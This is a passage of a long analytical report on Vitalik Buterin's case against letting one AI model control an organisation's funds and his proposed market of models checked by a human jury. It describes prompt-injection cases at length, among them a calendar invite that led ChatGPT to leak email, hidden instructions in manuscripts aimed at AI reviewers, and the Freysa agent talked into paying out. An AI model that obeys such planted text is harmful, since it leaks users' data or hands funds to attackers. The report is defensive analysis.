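# Vitalik Buterin's argument against naive AI governance

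## The September 2025 posts and what prompted them

In September 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued on the social network X that no organisation should let an AI model hand out its money, because people who want the money will manipulate the model. He proposed instead an open market in which anyone may enter a model and a human jury spot-checks the results. This report uses "AI governance" as Buterin did, to mean letting a model make an organisation's decisions, such as whom to fund, although the phrase usually refers to laws and policies about AI.

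A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together, so no single operator can rewrite it. The Ethereum blockchain also runs programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Buterin writes on subjects well outside cryptocurrency, and Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, recommended him to *Fortune* readers for that reason.

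In crypto, the obvious candidates for government by AI are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that hold money and make decisions through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain. A DAO can face a steady stream of proposals about grants, fees and software changes. Few members vote, and those who do cannot study everything. In a later post quoted in Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, Buterin said the core weakness of DAOs was a shortage of attention. A model that can read every proposal looks like a remedy. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, crypto traders also already used AI widely for trading bots and portfolio management, and automating the running of whole projects seemed the natural next step.

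Systems of this kind are AI agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can take actions such as sending a message, changing a record or making a payment. Their characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. According to an *Economist* article that Willison (2025) quotes, the programmer Simon Willison and others independently coined the term in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Failures in commercial use soon followed. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers realised that it would follow their instructions.

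A jailbreak, in the strict sense, is an input, often typed by the user, that makes a model ignore its own rules. Buterin uses the word loosely to include prompt injection. A jailbreak is ordinary text and gives an attacker only the powers the model already has, though these are enough to steal funds if the model is an agent with access to a treasury. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* overstated what a jailbreak does, describing it as code that gives an attacker administrative access.

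### The ChatGPT demonstration

On 10 September 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT full support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that its rival Anthropic had introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI models to outside software. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode*, users could now have ChatGPT update records, raise invoices or issue refunds in other companies' services, as well as fetch data from them, without leaving the conversation.

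Users had to enable a "developer mode" to use this. OpenAI's guide, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, calls the feature "powerful but dangerous" and lists prompt injection among the risks. By default, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before any action that writes or changes something. Users can have it remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, but the guide advises doing so only with applications they trust.

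Two days after the launch, Eito Miyamura, founder of the security company EdisonWatch, published a demonstration in which ChatGPT searched a user's inbox and sent private email to an outsider. The attacker needed only the victim's email address to send an unsolicited calendar invitation containing the planted instructions. The victim did not have to accept it. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* explained that the attack worked if the victim just asked ChatGPT to look at the calendar and help prepare for the day. This is indirect prompt injection. 3DTested's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* described the instructions as hidden inside data that the assistant is allowed to read.

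The attack required the victim to have turned on developer mode, connected the relevant accounts and approved ChatGPT's actions by hand, so the risk depends partly on how readily users give approval. Miyamura argued that people tire of deciding and will "click approve, approve, approve". That is plausible, but a staged demonstration cannot show how often real users would approve such a request. EdisonWatch also had a commercial interest in the subject, since its business is monitoring how companies' AI systems interact with their software.

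The weakness was neither new nor specific to OpenAI. In August 2025 the security firm SafeBreach showed that an attacker could use a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini delete calendar events, reveal the victim's location and control appliances in the victim's home. Another firm, Zenity, showed attacks that month on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, the coding tool Cursor and others. SecurityWeek noted that EdisonWatch did not report its finding to OpenAI because AI companies already knew of the general problem. This strengthens Buterin's example, because his argument depends on a persistent weakness in models that read strangers' text, rather than a bug that OpenAI could have patched the following week. However, the ChatGPT attack required human approval, while an AI that allocated funds on its own authority would lack even the weak check of a tired user's approval.

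### What Buterin wrote

Buterin replied to Miyamura on Saturday 13 September, writing that the demonstration was "also why naive 'AI governance' is a bad idea". He predicted that if an AI hands out funding, people "WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can (capitals in the original). The prediction is at least as much about applicants as about models, because once a model decides who gets paid, everyone who wants to be paid has a reason to tamper with what it reads.

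Buterin limited his objection to "naive" AI governance, and in the same post he recommended an arrangement that uses a good deal of AI, which he called the info finance approach. As The Daily Hodl (2025) and other outlets reported, anyone can contribute a model to an open market, anyone can trigger a spot check on the models, and a human jury evaluates what the check finds. Buterin called this "institution design" and thought it inherently more robust, for two reasons that CryptoSlate relayed. It supplies a diversity of models in real time, and it gives model submitters and outside speculators an incentive to watch for problems and correct them. He argued from incentives and reported no test of the design.

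Buterin coined the term "info finance" in a November 2024 essay, after betting on the US presidential election had drawn wide attention to prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a later outcome, so the price serves as a forecast. Buterin regarded election betting as only the first application. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition, in which one starts "from a fact that you want to know" and then designs a market to draw that information out of the participants. He described the result as a three-sided market, in which bettors make predictions, readers read them, and the market provides the forecasts as a public good.

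It is less clear whether that idea works for funding. In one of the first replies, Sreeram Kannan, founder of the Ethereum-based project EigenLayer, asked whether Buterin had a version of info finance for public goods, which are projects that benefit many people but are hard to charge for. Bets on an election can be settled once there is a result, but the question of which project most deserves money may never have a correct answer, so Kannan thought markets of this kind looked very weak for public goods. ForkLog reported that he also expected developers to solve jailbreaking fairly quickly.

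Two further remarks by Buterin read like answers to Kannan, although AMBCrypto's *Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin*, which quoted them, did not report whom he was addressing. On the missing correct answer, he said, "You always have to bootstrap from some ground truth signal that you trust." Engineers use "ground truth" for the answers they treat as correct when scoring a system. Realistically, Buterin thought, these should come from a human jury, with each juror "aided by all the LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). The jurors he had in mind would therefore consult AI and then decide for themselves, which leaves open how far a planted instruction could reach them through their own assistants.

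The other remark addresses the hope that developers will soon fix jailbreaks. Buterin wrote that jailbreaking is "not a binary", because there is also "lower-grade goodharting". The term comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He compared this to a fraudster wearing a suit to look trustworthy. An applicant who learns which phrases and formats a model rewards, and writes accordingly, has injected no instructions and broken none of the model's rules, so even a perfect defence against planted commands would not stop them. The remark is short but important, because without it the whole case would depend on a technical flaw that might one day be fixed.

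In another post, quoted by CryptoSlate, Buterin addressed the enthusiasm for "AI as a governor". He called it risky "both for traditional AI safety reasons" and because in the near term it would create a "big value-destructive splat". The second reason evidently refers to financial loss, either because someone empties the fund or because the scheme collapses. He didn't explain the safety reasons in the post, so his longer essays are the place to look for them.

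Buterin's objection to putting AI in charge of a system did not rule out other uses of AI on Ethereum. On 15 September, two days after his reply to Miyamura, the developer Davide Crapis announced a new AI team at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network's development. Part of the team's job was to give AI agents ways to pay one another and coordinate on Ethereum, which involves using the blockchain rather than governing it.

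### The connection with d/acc

Buterin's general position on AI is called d/acc. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto praising technology and markets. The "effective accelerationism" movement, or e/acc, wanted faster technological progress in nearly every area. Buterin shared much of its enthusiasm but held that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, in preference to those that favour attack or concentrate power.

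Buterin did not use the term in the September posts that the press quoted, so the evidence for the link comes from his other writing, where it is not hard to find.

Buterin had already objected to concentrated power in his 2023 essay, where he complained that too many plans for averting catastrophe rely on giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" and trusting them to use it well. His example was OpenAI's board, five people who had just tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, based on information they would not disclose. He had also run polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolised by a single body or delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine polls. The polls were small and reached people who follow Buterin online, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but they show what he was worried about.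 A DAO that lets one model control its treasury also gives considerable power to whoever trains and operates that model.

Buterin also argues in the essay that people should stay in control, which is probably what the "traditional AI safety reasons" refer to. He feared that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, or leave humans comfortable but powerless, like pets. He preferred to build tools that extend human thinking, with human feedback at each step of a decision, so that people have less incentive to leave the high-level planning to the machine.

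By January 2025 Buterin had combined these commitments with a method for distributing money. In the follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he restated the programme and asked for AI tools in preference to "highly-autonomous-agents". He also described Deep Funding, a project for dividing money among open-source software projects. Anyone may submit AI models, and a jury answers a small sample of the questions to determine which models to trust. He summarized the approach as "Open market of AIs as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". He claimed, among other advantages, that it reduces exposure to the bias of any single AI and of the people who train and run it. This was essentially his September proposal, eight months earlier. In the same essay he named AI as an ingredient in governance, with Deep Funding and info finance as the examples.

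On 11 August 2025, a month before the September posts, Buterin agreed with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and wrote that it frustrated him how much AI development tries to be "as 'agentic' as possible", in a post that Coinspeaker reproduced. He argued that more paths for human input improve both output and safety. He was much more excited about openly available models with good editing functions than about models that only create things from scratch, according to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*. The remarks concerned tools for individual users and didn't mention treasuries. But a jury that can overrule a model is also a path for human input, and ForkLog mentioned the August complaint in its report on the September posts. Buterin was still making the complaint in February 2026, when ForkLog reported his objections to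 an agent built to earn money and copy itself without human help.

Part of the 2023 essay fits less well with a market of models. In it, Buterin considered keeping AI safe by having many competing systems, so that none grows much stronger than the rest, but he doubted that the balance would last. He cited Ethereum's experience with Prysm, its most popular software, whose share of the network had fallen from above 70% to under 45% only because people worked to reduce it rather than leaving it to the market. He was worried then about superintelligent systems acting independently, which are very different from models that submit funding recommendations for a jury to check. But a market of models can also drift towards a single dominant supplier, and Buterin's account of Ethereum suggests that keeping it diverse would take deliberate effort.

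## Why Buterin rejects a single AI in charge of the money

Buterin needed only one sentence about jailbreaks and money to make his case. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. To decide who deserves money, the AI has to read what the applicants write.
2. The AI cannot reliably tell material it should assess from instructions it should obey.
3. Applicants gain directly if they can steer it.
4. Anyone who finds a way to steer it can use it again, and others can copy them.

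If all four hold, an AI with the final say over a fund will end up paying the applicants who are best at steering it. But the argument only applies when a single model stays the same long enough for people to learn its weaknesses and nobody can overrule it. A planted instruction can also mislead an AI that summarises proposals for voters, but the voters can still read the originals, and no money moves until they decide.

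Ordinary software can keep its program separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so text it reads can act as instructions. According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may therefore never fully solve prompt injection within the model itself. Judging grants makes the problem worse because an application is supposed to influence the decision, so the model can't simply ignore all persuasive text.

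### What people do when an AI is judging

Academic peer review offers some evidence that people will try to manipulate an AI judge. Reviewers help decide which papers get published, and some use a chatbot to read them. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported in *'Positive review only'* that it had found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The Japan Times put the number of papers at 17, mostly in computer science. A later analysis, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), covers 18 manuscripts, with instructions ranging from a simple request for a positive review to a detailed framework for the evaluation.

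One defence of the practice is that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI when they shouldn't have. The analysis rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, and a trap would work without a request for praise. Authors could also insert the text for the review and delete it before publication, so the true number of cases may be higher. The evidence shows that authors were willing to try hidden instructions under their own names, even though no journal had announced that an AI would be deciding. It doesn't show that a hidden instruction got a paper accepted. The publisher Elsevier bans AI from peer review altogether.

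In Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, an AI agent controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, and players paid for each message in which they tried to talk it into handing the pot over. According to Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, 195 people sent 482 messages, and the price of a message had risen to $444.36 by the end. The agent kept the pot through 481 messages and transferred all of it after the next one. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* put the final prize at $47,316.05. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an incident monitor entry, lists the transfer as realised harm to property, which seems severe for a game that people had paid to try to win.

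By the end of the game, a message to Freysa cost $444 and the prize was $47,316, so sending one was worthwhile for anyone who thought it had at least about a 1% chance of success. An applicant to a grant fund would usually pay no such fee, so much longer odds would still be tempting. The game does not show how a 2026 model would do in Freysa's place.

### Whether jailbreaks are a short-term problem

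Fifteen months after Sreeram Kannan predicted that developers would soon solve jailbreaking, he looks partly right.

In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models best defended against prompt injection. Even so, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred would have been above 99%, so some of the test situations evidently resisted repeated attacks.

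By July 2026 the test results were much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes resistance to prompt injection as the model's largest gain in its tests of agent safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate on a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the newer model did as well or better on every such test it published. In October, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) relayed OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, which were 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for grants, since the model would receive applicants' text as material to read. TechRepublic's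 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same gap for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6.

Zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as slightly over 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 100 dishonest applicants each had the success rate that Gray Swan measured for Opus 5, about two would get through on average. That might be tolerable if each could win only a small grant, but not if one could take the whole fund.

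These rates also come from agents that write code or use a browser, and nobody has published a rate for an AI that reads grant applications. The rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had broken through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. Another VentureBeat article reported that attackers hijacked the Opus 4.8 browser agent about 31% of the time before safeguards took effect. It also found that the big labs disclose such results too unevenly for quick comparisons.

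In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In July four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) described research in which training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over, so its size is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

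OpenAI had already conceded the general point in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), where it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that firm guarantees are hard to give. Kannan's forecast therefore holds up fairly well as a claim about how often attacks succeed, but it is a much weaker reason to give a model control of a fund, because attackers choose when to try and need to succeed only once.

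### Spending limits and human gullibility

ForkLog quoted another reply to Buterin, in which a user suggested using smart contracts to set what the AI may do. The user compared this to a multisig wallet, which releases money only when several people sign, and thought the arrangement would also let people audit the logic of each decision.

A contract can limit losses by capping each grant, setting a monthly ceiling and delaying every payment by a week so that people have time to object, but it cannot check whether a permitted payment is deserved. Suppose a fund holds $1 million and caps grants at $20,000. Someone who knows how to steer the model could file 20 applications under different names and collect $400,000 without breaking the contract's rules. The claim about auditing is also doubtful, because the contract, which anyone can read, does not explain why the model chose a particular recipient.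 A multisig wallet is safe because an attacker has to fool or bribe several signers, whereas a single model amounts to one signer.

In an essay on fair institutions, Buterin (2020) recommended such precautions for funding schemes that people might not trust: limiting how much money a scheme can draw on, having its rewards fade unless people renew them, and letting users abandon it if it goes wrong. By that standard, he would have little reason to object to a small, capped experiment with an AI judge. The caps would limit how much money its mistakes could waste, but they would not improve its choices.

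Another reply to Buterin is that people are easy to manipulate too. One user accused him of hypocrisy for refusing to let AI fund public goods because people would bias it. The user did not explain the charge, but most likely meant that people already bias the humans who allocate the money. OpenAI similarly compares prompt injection to the scams that have always targeted people online. The Decoder objected that this comparison shifts responsibility away from OpenAI, because users can learn to recognise scams but only the developer can fix the model.

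Buterin's premise about repetition gives him a better answer. A fraudster who persuades one committee member still has to persuade the others, and cannot practise on copies of them beforehand. When every application goes to the same model, a trick that works once will work on all of them until somebody notices. This difference doesn't show that committees do better overall, since they have other failings, such as favouring friends. The comparison remains open without figures for how often human grant-makers pay undeserving applicants. The argument also assumes that committee members read the applications themselves, which the peer-review case gives some reason to doubt.

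### AI as a player and AI as the rules

In his January 2024 essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, Buterin explained why the AI's position matters, distinguishing AI as a player in a game from AI as the rules of the game. A "game" here is any arrangement in which people's choices and fixed rules together determine who gets what.

Buterin distinguished between AI as a player in a game and AI as part of the game's rules. A trading bot is a player because it bids in a market whose rules exist without it. If someone fools the bot, its owner loses money and other traders profit by correcting the error. An AI that decides which projects get paid is part of the rules. If someone fools it, the wrong decision stands, and no other participant can profit from correcting it. Buterin thought AI players were the most workable combination of AI and crypto, since bots had traded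 on blockchains for years, but he urged great caution about using AI as the rules.

Buterin was cautious because both keeping the model secret and publishing it create problems. If the operator keeps it secret, outsiders cannot check how it decides and must trust the operator, which is what people use a blockchain to avoid. If the operator publishes it, an attacker can download it, test any number of applications on a private copy, and submit only the one that works.

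OpenAI's account of its security work supports the worry that publishing a model would help attackers. The company trained an AI attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent and let it rehearse each attack on a simulation of the agent before committing to it. In one resulting attack, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says access to its models' private reasoning gives its attacker an advantage over outsiders. Publishing a model would give outsiders much of that advantage. Freysa's makers published part of their system by letting anyone inspect the agent's instructions and source code, which Willison thought made the contest more credible than one with a hidden prompt.

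Cryptography offers a partial solution. An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision came from a particular model while keeping that model hidden. Buterin considered this in the 2024 essay, but noted that the proofs require a lot of extra computing and that attackers can still learn about a hidden model by watching its answers. A public fund would reveal those answers every round by showing which applications succeeded.

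If developers solved prompt injection completely, publishing the model would be much less dangerous. Applicants could still use a private copy to adjust their wording until it got a favorable result, which Buterin calls "lower-grade goodharting". Solving prompt injection would not weaken the objection to a secret model, which concerns the operator's honesty.

### Credible neutrality and the power to upgrade

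Buterin's most general objection applies even if nobody attacks the system. In the 2020 essay he argued that any mechanism for deciding high-stakes questions should be credibly neutral, meaning that people can see from its design that it does not favour or disfavour anyone in particular. The rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" meets this standard, but a rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code does not, even if Bob deserves them. (ETH is Ethereum's currency, and miners were the people whose computers added new blocks of transactions at the time.) Even a relatively uneducated observer exposed to hostile propaganda must be able to see that the mechanism is fair, because people will not stay in a system that they expect others to abandon.

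He gave four rules for building such a mechanism. In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 2025), he applied them to language models and concluded that a model satisfies none.

| Rule | Reason for it | Why a language model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do not write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism | Results should come from what participants do | Training leaves the model with preferences about people and outcomes |
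| Use open source code and let the public verify that it runs correctly | People need to check that the operator follows the rules | People can run a published model, but they cannot read its billions of numbers as rules |
| Keep it simple | Every extra setting is a place to hide a privilege | It is among the most complex objects that anyone has built |
| Do not change it too often | Each change is a chance to help friends and hurt enemies | Developers replace their models every few months |

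The last row has aged well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September.

The problem with this argument is that it also rules out much else. Buterin himself lists a government committee that distributes $1 billion among people trying to cure cancer as one example of a mechanism that is not credibly neutral. A committee of experts is neither simple nor open to inspection, so the four rules give no reason to prefer it to an AI. Buterin also rejected the demand for perfect neutrality. He wanted mechanisms to solve the problem at hand as well, and would accept an imperfect one until somebody found a better one. Failing all four tests therefore counts against an AI judge but does not rule it out. The rules do support keeping the mechanism itself simple and leaving the complicated judgements to its participants, who may be AIs. This is the same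 distinction between players and rules that he made in 2024, but the argument for it here does not mention jailbreaks.

In the same 2025 essay, Buterin also argued that whoever decides when to replace the model, and with what, is the real ruler, even if the AI appears to make the decisions. A DAO could vote on each upgrade, but the members who lacked the attention to study grant proposals would then have to judge AI models, which are far harder to understand.

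Security updates make this problem worse. OpenAI protects its browser agent by continually searching for new attacks and retraining the model against them, and it has sent one retrained version to all users of its Atlas browser. A fund that relied on such a model would need these updates to stay safe, but each one would give it a slightly different judge that its members had not chosen. A permanent fix for prompt injection would remove this reason to change the model, but the fund would still have to decide whether to adopt each more capable successor, and who makes that decision.

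## How a market of models checked by a human jury would work

In Buterin's market of models, a new model can replace an older one by matching the jury's answers more closely, so nobody has to vote on the upgrade. The rules of the competition can fit on one page.

### Why cheap AI makes very small markets workable

The design grew out of info finance. Buterin's *From Prediction Markets to Information Finance* (2024) was mostly about questions much smaller than a presidential election. He imagined millions of small markets, each on a decision that matters only slightly. Such markets have usually worked badly, because a skilled trader won't spend a day on analysis to earn a few hundred dollars, and small questions attract too few naive traders for the skilled ones to profit from. Many people argue that these markets cannot work without a subsidy.

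A model can study a question far more cheaply than a person can. Buterin therefore expected AI to produce reasonably good information "even on markets with $10 of volume", as quoted by Marginal Revolution, and thought that any subsidy a market still needed would be affordable. HODL FM reported that, more broadly, he blamed limited human attention for the disappointing record of prediction markets, decentralised governance and some unusual voting and auction systems. The $10 figure was a forecast, and he gave no results from markets of that size.

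Small markets are also cheap to manipulate. Buterin warned against completely trusting prices even in large betting markets, because if everybody believed the prices, anyone with enough money could move them and nobody would dare bet the other way. Something outside the market therefore has to settle who was right.

In futarchy, a system of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed, people vote on goals and bet on how to achieve them, and a later measurement settles the bets. Suppose the members of a DAO vote to maximise its number of users and must choose between proposals A and B. Traders bet on which proposal the DAO will choose. They also trade a contract for each proposal, which pays according to the number of users if the DAO chooses that proposal and pays nothing otherwise. If the market gives A a 50% chance and the A contract trades at 600, the implied forecast is 600 divided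 by 0.5, or 1,200 users under A. The DAO compares this with the forecast for B and picks the proposal with the higher forecast.

Futarchy needs a number that somebody can check afterwards. One proposal to the organisers of Devcon, an Ethereum conference, was to use prediction markets to forecast attendance at possible locations. That could work because people can count the visitors, but there is no such number for how much a software project deserved its grant.

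### Distilled human judgement

Buterin's essay also credits Hanson with a way around this. Suppose a community trusts a slow and expensive method of judging, such as a panel that studies each case for a week. For every decision, the community opens a market on what the panel would say if asked. In 99.99% of cases, nobody asks the panel, and the organisers can return everyone's money, pay out nothing, or settle the bets according to whether the price ended closer to yes or no. The organisers pick the other 0.01% at random, by trading volume, or both. In those cases, the panel gives a verdict, which the organisers use to settle the bets.

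If the selection is random, traders cannot tell which markets the panel will settle, so they have a financial reason to predict the panel's judgment in all of them. Buterin called the result a "distilled" version of the panel, after the AI technique of training a small model to imitate a large one. Settling the unchecked markets by their final price looks like the riskiest option, because traders could then profit by pushing the price instead of predicting the panel's judgment.

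His percentages were illustrative, but they show how much the scheme depends on cheap AI. A trader who would make $10 in a market that goes to the panel makes a tenth of a cent per market on average. No person would read a grant application for that, but a program that read a million of them would expect to earn $1,000, and would profit if its costs were lower.

Buterin became interested in applying this to grants because he thought Ethereum's existing funding schemes had become popularity contests. Projects had to campaign for themselves on social media, and those doing background work struggled to raise much. He wanted to trace which projects had contributed to each success, and by how much, and then which other projects those had relied on. The main difficulty was setting these shares in a way that people could not manipulate.

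Applied to grants, distilled human judgement looks more like a contest between lists than a market with prices:

1. The organisers draw up all the questions. Each one asks how much credit one project deserves compared with another.
2. Each submitter enters a full list that gives every project a share of the money. Submitters can use an AI model, a simple formula or their own knowledge.
3. The jury answers a small sample of the questions carefully. Submitters don't know which ones, so they have to do well on all of them.
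4. A formula scores the lists against the jury's answers.
5. The organisers look for the blend of lists that scores best, such as 70% of one list and 30% of another. The blend divides the money among all the projects, including those that the jury never considered.
6. Submitters share a separate prize in proportion to their weight in the blend. A submitter whose list makes up 30% of the blend gets 30% of the prize.

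The jury compares two projects at a time because people find it easier to say that one project deserves about four times as much credit as another than to say what percentage of a large fund each should get.

### The score and a worked example

Suppose a list gives project A the share x_A and project B the share x_B, and the jury says that B deserves r times as much credit as A. The list's error on that answer is

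(log x_B − log x_A − log r)²

and its score is the sum of these errors over all the jury's answers. Lower is better, and a list that matches every answer exactly scores zero. The logarithms make the formula treat ratios evenly: if the jury says 4, a list that implies 8 does exactly as badly as one that implies 2. Squaring penalises large errors heavily, so a list that is wrong by a factor of 4 does four times as badly as one that is wrong by a factor of 2.

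This constructed example has three projects and three lists. Lists 1 and 2 are honest attempts. List 3 comes from a model that project C has tricked, and it gives C 90% of the money. The table shows the scores of the lists and two possible blends, using natural logarithms, in two cases. In the first, the jury says only that B deserves 4 times as much as A. In the second, it also says that B deserves 4 times as much as C.

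| List or blend | Shares of A, B and C | Score with B = 4 × A only | Score after adding B = 4 × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| List 2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| List 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 1.92 | 20.21 |
| 2/3 of list 1, 1/3 of list 2 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 of list 2, 0.73 of list 3 | 0.06, 0.25, 0.68 | 0 | 5.62 |

With only one answer from the jury, both blends fit perfectly. The first gives C about 17% of the money, and the second gives it 68%. List 3 scores worst by itself, but mixing in some of list 2 corrects the ratio between A and B, and the score does not yet depend on C. If the organisers happened to choose the second blend, the submitter of the tricked list would also collect 73% of the prize.

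With the jury's second answer, B deserves 4 times as much as A and 4 times as much as C, so A and C must receive equal shares. Lists 1 and 2 already give them equal shares, but list 3 gives C far more than A, so its weight must fall to zero. The only blend that still matches the jury's answers exactly is two-thirds of list 1 and one-third of list 2.

The protection therefore depends on what the jury checks and on how many answers it gives relative to the number of lists. Weights must add up to one, so three lists leave two weights to choose, and here two answers were enough to fix them. A contest with 50 lists and 20 jury answers could have many blends that fit well by luck, including some that strongly favour a project like C. The organisers could guard against this by holding back some of the jury's answers and testing the chosen blend on them.

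### The challenge rule

Random checks are bad at catching a trick that benefits one project among many. If 1,000 projects apply and the jury compares 100 pairs at random, it has about an 82% chance of never looking at a particular project. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 1,500 comparisons, a lot of work for a jury that is supposed to think carefully.

The challenge rule directs the jury to the answers that need checking. Anyone who thinks an answer is wrong can force the jury to check it, and is paid if the jury agrees and fined if it does not. In the example, a rival who saw that C was about to receive 68% of the money would demand a comparison between B and C, and the jury's answer would eliminate list 3. The payment gives outsiders a reason to search for planted instructions, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a single AI judge may earn more by exploiting it than by reporting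 it.

The fine keeps people from flooding the jury with cases. If a successful challenge pays $300 and a failed one costs $100, anyone more than 25% sure of being right can expect to profit by challenging. The organisers can raise the fine if the jury has too many cases, though a high fine would also deter people with good objections and little money.

If the challenger's reward comes out of the fund, a submitter could plant an obvious error, have a friend challenge it, and split the proceeds with them. Taking the reward from the submitter who made the error would prevent this. People also need to see the results before the fund pays out, but after entries have closed, because otherwise latecomers could copy the best lists. Challengers can easily spot a jump to 68%, but they may miss a project that has raised its share from 0.1% to 0.15% in a field of 1,000.

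### Models that make the same mistakes

Buterin saw the diversity of models as one of his design's strengths. Diversity helps only if text that fools one model doesn't fool some other model, and even models from different companies can make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. These were ordinary test mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how often an instruction that hijacks one model would hijack another.

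Blending can't correct an error that all the lists share. If every list gives C at least 40% of the money, every blend of them does too, whatever the jury says. But one sound list may be enough, and it doesn't have to come from an AI. In a majority vote, nine tricked models would outvote one sound model, whereas in this design the jury's answers can move all the weight to the sound one, provided that the jury checks C.

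The prize also encourages submitters to differ from one another. An exact copy of a popular list adds nothing to the blend, while a list that corrects an error in all the others can receive most of the weight. In the example, lists 1 and 2 both earn money because they are wrong in opposite directions, with the first putting B at 3 times A and the second at 8 times. So the design can still work when many models are similar, as long as at least one submitter has submitted something different and the jury asks the right questions.

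### Whether there is a right answer to find

Kannan objected that there is no correct answer to what is best to fund. His objection was aimed at conditional markets, the kind that futarchy uses, and it is strong against them. A fund could choose a measurable goal such as downloads, but projects would then optimize for downloads.

Distilled human judgement avoids the difficulty by having submitters predict the jury's verdict, which the jury actually gives on the questions it checks. ForkLog reported no direct answer from Buterin to Kannan, but Buterin's remark about starting from a trusted signal amounts to the same reply.

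This reply shows that the contest can have a winner, but not that the winning list is a good way to spend money. Suppose the jurors prefer projects they have heard of. Submitters who notice this will score best by favouring famous projects, and the blend will apply the same preference to hundreds of projects that the jury never saw. The fund would then again reward popularity, which Buterin wanted to avoid, and the scores couldn't reveal the problem because they only measure agreement with the jury.

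Buterin pointed to experiments that used markets to predict which published scientific results would hold up if researchers repeated the work, and he thought they had gone well so far. But asking a second jury gives another set of opinions, not evidence about the world as repeating an experiment does.

One careless or bribed juror can also shift the result a long way, because of how the formula combines answers. If three jurors compare the same two projects and say that B deserves 2, 4 and 8 times as much as A, the ratio with the lowest total error is 4, the geometric mean. If the third juror says 1,000 instead of 8, the best ratio rises to 20. Using the median answer would keep the ratio at 4, and capping extreme answers would limit the damage.

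The case for distilled human judgement over an ordinary committee is that it makes better use of the jurors' attention, not that the jurors have better taste. A committee that decided every grant itself could have all the same biases as the jury, and would have much less time for each decision.

### Pressure on the jury

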